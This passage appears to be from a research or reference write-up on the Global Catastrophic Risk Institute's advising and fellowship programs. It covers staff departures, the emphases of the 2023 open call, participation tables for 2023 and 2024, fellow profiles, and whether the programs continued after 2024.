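The annual report announced that Andrea Owe would leave at the end of 2022. Owe first came to GCRI as an intern in 2018, while studying for a master's degree in philosophy, and joined the staff in 2021. GCRI credited six publications to Owe's expertise in ethics. Owe also wrote about the moral standing of nonhumans, the subject of two of the nine projects in the 2021 call, so the institute also lost someone who could have worked with collaborators in that area.

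McKenna Fitzgerald's departure in January 2023 was a more direct loss for the advising program, because Fitzgerald had handled its inquiries. The annual report did not mention the departure, so GCRI may have drawn up its 2023 plans before it knew about it.

Both departures came too late to explain the small 2022 class. They left the two co-founders, Baum and Barrett, as the only team members. That month, GCRI said in a statement that its team now consisted entirely of white men from very similar backgrounds, and that it was not happy about this. It later described 2023 as "a relatively quiet year" in which it reconsidered the direction of its work.

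### The 2023 open call

GCRI opened its next call in August 2023, three months later in the year than in 2021 and 2022, and asked people to write to Baum. GCRI's *Open Call for Advisees and Collaborators, August 2023* (2023) still welcomed questions about any catastrophic risk, but it emphasised five themes:

- **Diversity and inclusion:** GCRI wanted to support people from underrepresented groups and to meet others who could help them succeed in the field. It linked this theme to its January statement.
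- **AI governance:** It offered help to people starting careers in public policy or company rules on AI, and to those already in such work who wanted to improve.
- **AI politics:** Some critics objected to discussing catastrophic AI risk at all, and GCRI wanted to help people who had to deal with that opposition.
- **Public scholarship:** It hoped to build up a community of people who could write or broadcast about catastrophic risk for a general audience.
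- **Students and early-career professionals:** It offered guidance and contacts to people who were unsure how they might fit into the field.

The fourth theme came directly from the change of strategy. Public work may have left GCRI less time for collaborators in 2022, but a year later GCRI was recruiting people to do that work.

The themes described people GCRI wanted to support, whereas the 2021 list had described work it wanted done. GCRI also did not mention money for project work or the chance of becoming a fellow, both of which it had mentioned in 2022. People could still join projects, but the call put more emphasis on group conversations, where participants with similar interests could meet. This suited a team of two, since one group conversation could replace several separate introductions.

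### Participation in 2023 and 2024

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Period counted | August 14 to October 10 | September 22 to November 9 |
| Responses to the open call | 44, plus 6 other inquiries | 28 |
| People spoken with | 43 | 23 |
| One-on-one calls | 44 | 23 |
| Group calls | 3 | none reported |
| Introductions | 54 | 16 |
| Countries where respondents lived | 15 | 13 |
| Fellows | 3 | 3 |

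In 2023, GCRI spoke with 86% of the people who wrote in, a larger share than in 2022 by either of its counts for that year, even though it had lost half of its staff (GCRI, 2023). It also made more introductions than in any earlier year, including 2021, when it spoke with almost twice as many people. GCRI does not say how many introductions came from the group calls, but its emphasis on networking at least produced more contacts per person.

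About half of the 2023 participants were interested in careers in AI governance. GCRI attributed part of the interest in AI policy to the recent prominence of large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Other participants worked on subjects such as biosecurity, recovery after a catastrophe, and extremists who might try to cause one.

The program shrank much more in 2024. *Summary of the 2024 Advising and Collaboration Program* (Baum, 2024) reports that 28 people responded to the call, compared with 73 in 2022. GCRI counted responses over 49 days in 2024 and 152 days in 2022, but the shorter period probably explains only part of the drop. Baum gave no reason for the drop.

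GCRI named three fellows in both years, although it spoke with 47% fewer people in 2024. Class size therefore seems to depend more on how many joint projects GCRI can take on than on how many people write in.

### Did the fellowship move towards established professionals?

One of the 2023 fellows worked with GCRI on the psychology of AI governance. The other two worked with GCRI while at new organisations focused on global catastrophic risk, one in Africa and one in the Spanish-speaking world.

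For the 2024 class, Baum (2024), in *2024 GCRI Fellowship Program*, gives a short profile of each fellow:

| Fellow | Position | Work with GCRI |
|---|---|---|
| Orlanda Gill, London | At British Pugwash, which works on international peace and security, and the associated Joseph Rotblat Trust | International peace, and the study of catastrophic risk in Japan and South Korea |
| Stephen Shore, Atlanta | Professor and director of the Greenberg School of Risk Science at Georgia State University | Links with the insurance industry, and undergraduate education |
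| Zakariyau Yusuf, Abuja | Director of the Tech Governance Project, a new organisation working on emerging technologies in Africa | Risk governance and the growth of the field in Africa |

At least five of the six fellows from these two years held positions in organisations, and at least two, Shore and Yusuf, were directors. GCRI described none of the six as a student, whereas the first class had included undergraduates and the 2022 class had included students as well as senior professionals.

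The profiles support a shift towards people with an organisation behind them, but not clearly towards more senior people. Shore was well established, but Yusuf led an organisation that was still new, and Gill's profile lists a master's degree and a regional specialism without any leadership post. Six people are also too few to show a firm trend, especially since GCRI had no rule about career stage.

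The change may have begun in 2022. Kilian already led a team at a government agency, and Vilhelmsson was a working researcher with a doctorate. Vilhelmsson was certainly in that class, because Baum (2023) calls the Swedish researcher "a 2022 GCRI Fellow" in *August 2023 Newsletter*.

A small team had a practical reason to work with people like these. A student might need months of guidance to finish a paper, while the director of an organisation could use existing contacts and work independently. The 2024 fellows' tasks fit this explanation, since they mostly involved building connections with an industry or a region, and none of the three profiles mentions a research paper. But GCRI did not say it preferred such people. Students also remained one of the five themes in its 2023 call, so the advising program still had a place for them even if fewer became fellows.

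### Is the program still running?

In late 2024 Barrett took a job at the US Department of Homeland Security. Baum explained in *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor* that the new job prevented Barrett from remaining GCRI's Director of Research. Barrett continued to advise the institute, but Baum was now the only member of the core team.

Baum wrote in that year's annual report that GCRI had considered disbanding. It decided to continue because it still saw a need for an independent institute that worked on all the catastrophic risks together. Baum took full responsibility for GCRI's small size, though he partly blamed it on a field that preferred to work on one risk at a time.

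The last open call on record is from September 2024, and the last known fellows are Gill, Shore and Yusuf. GCRI did not announce an end to either program. In December 2024, its page on getting involved still described the advising program as running every year "at irregular intervals". GCRI had also told people who missed the 2024 call that they could write anyway and it would include them in the next round.

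GCRI moved to a new website, gcri.org, on May 1, 2025. Baum's personal list of updates, which runs to January 2026, includes no open call or fellowship class after the move. This is only weak evidence that the programs stopped, because the list also omits the September 2024 call, which did take place. GCRI may have held a later round and announced it only on the new site.

The institute was still active in 2026. On a home page with a greeting from that July, Baum (2026) describes a series of articles on democracy and catastrophic risk and argues that experts should help citizens organise for better policies instead of only advising officials. GCRI also published a collection of articles on world peace by outside experts in March and a report on militaries by Baum and four colleagues in August. The home page does not mention the fellowship, but GCRI was clearly still working with people outside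 its staff.
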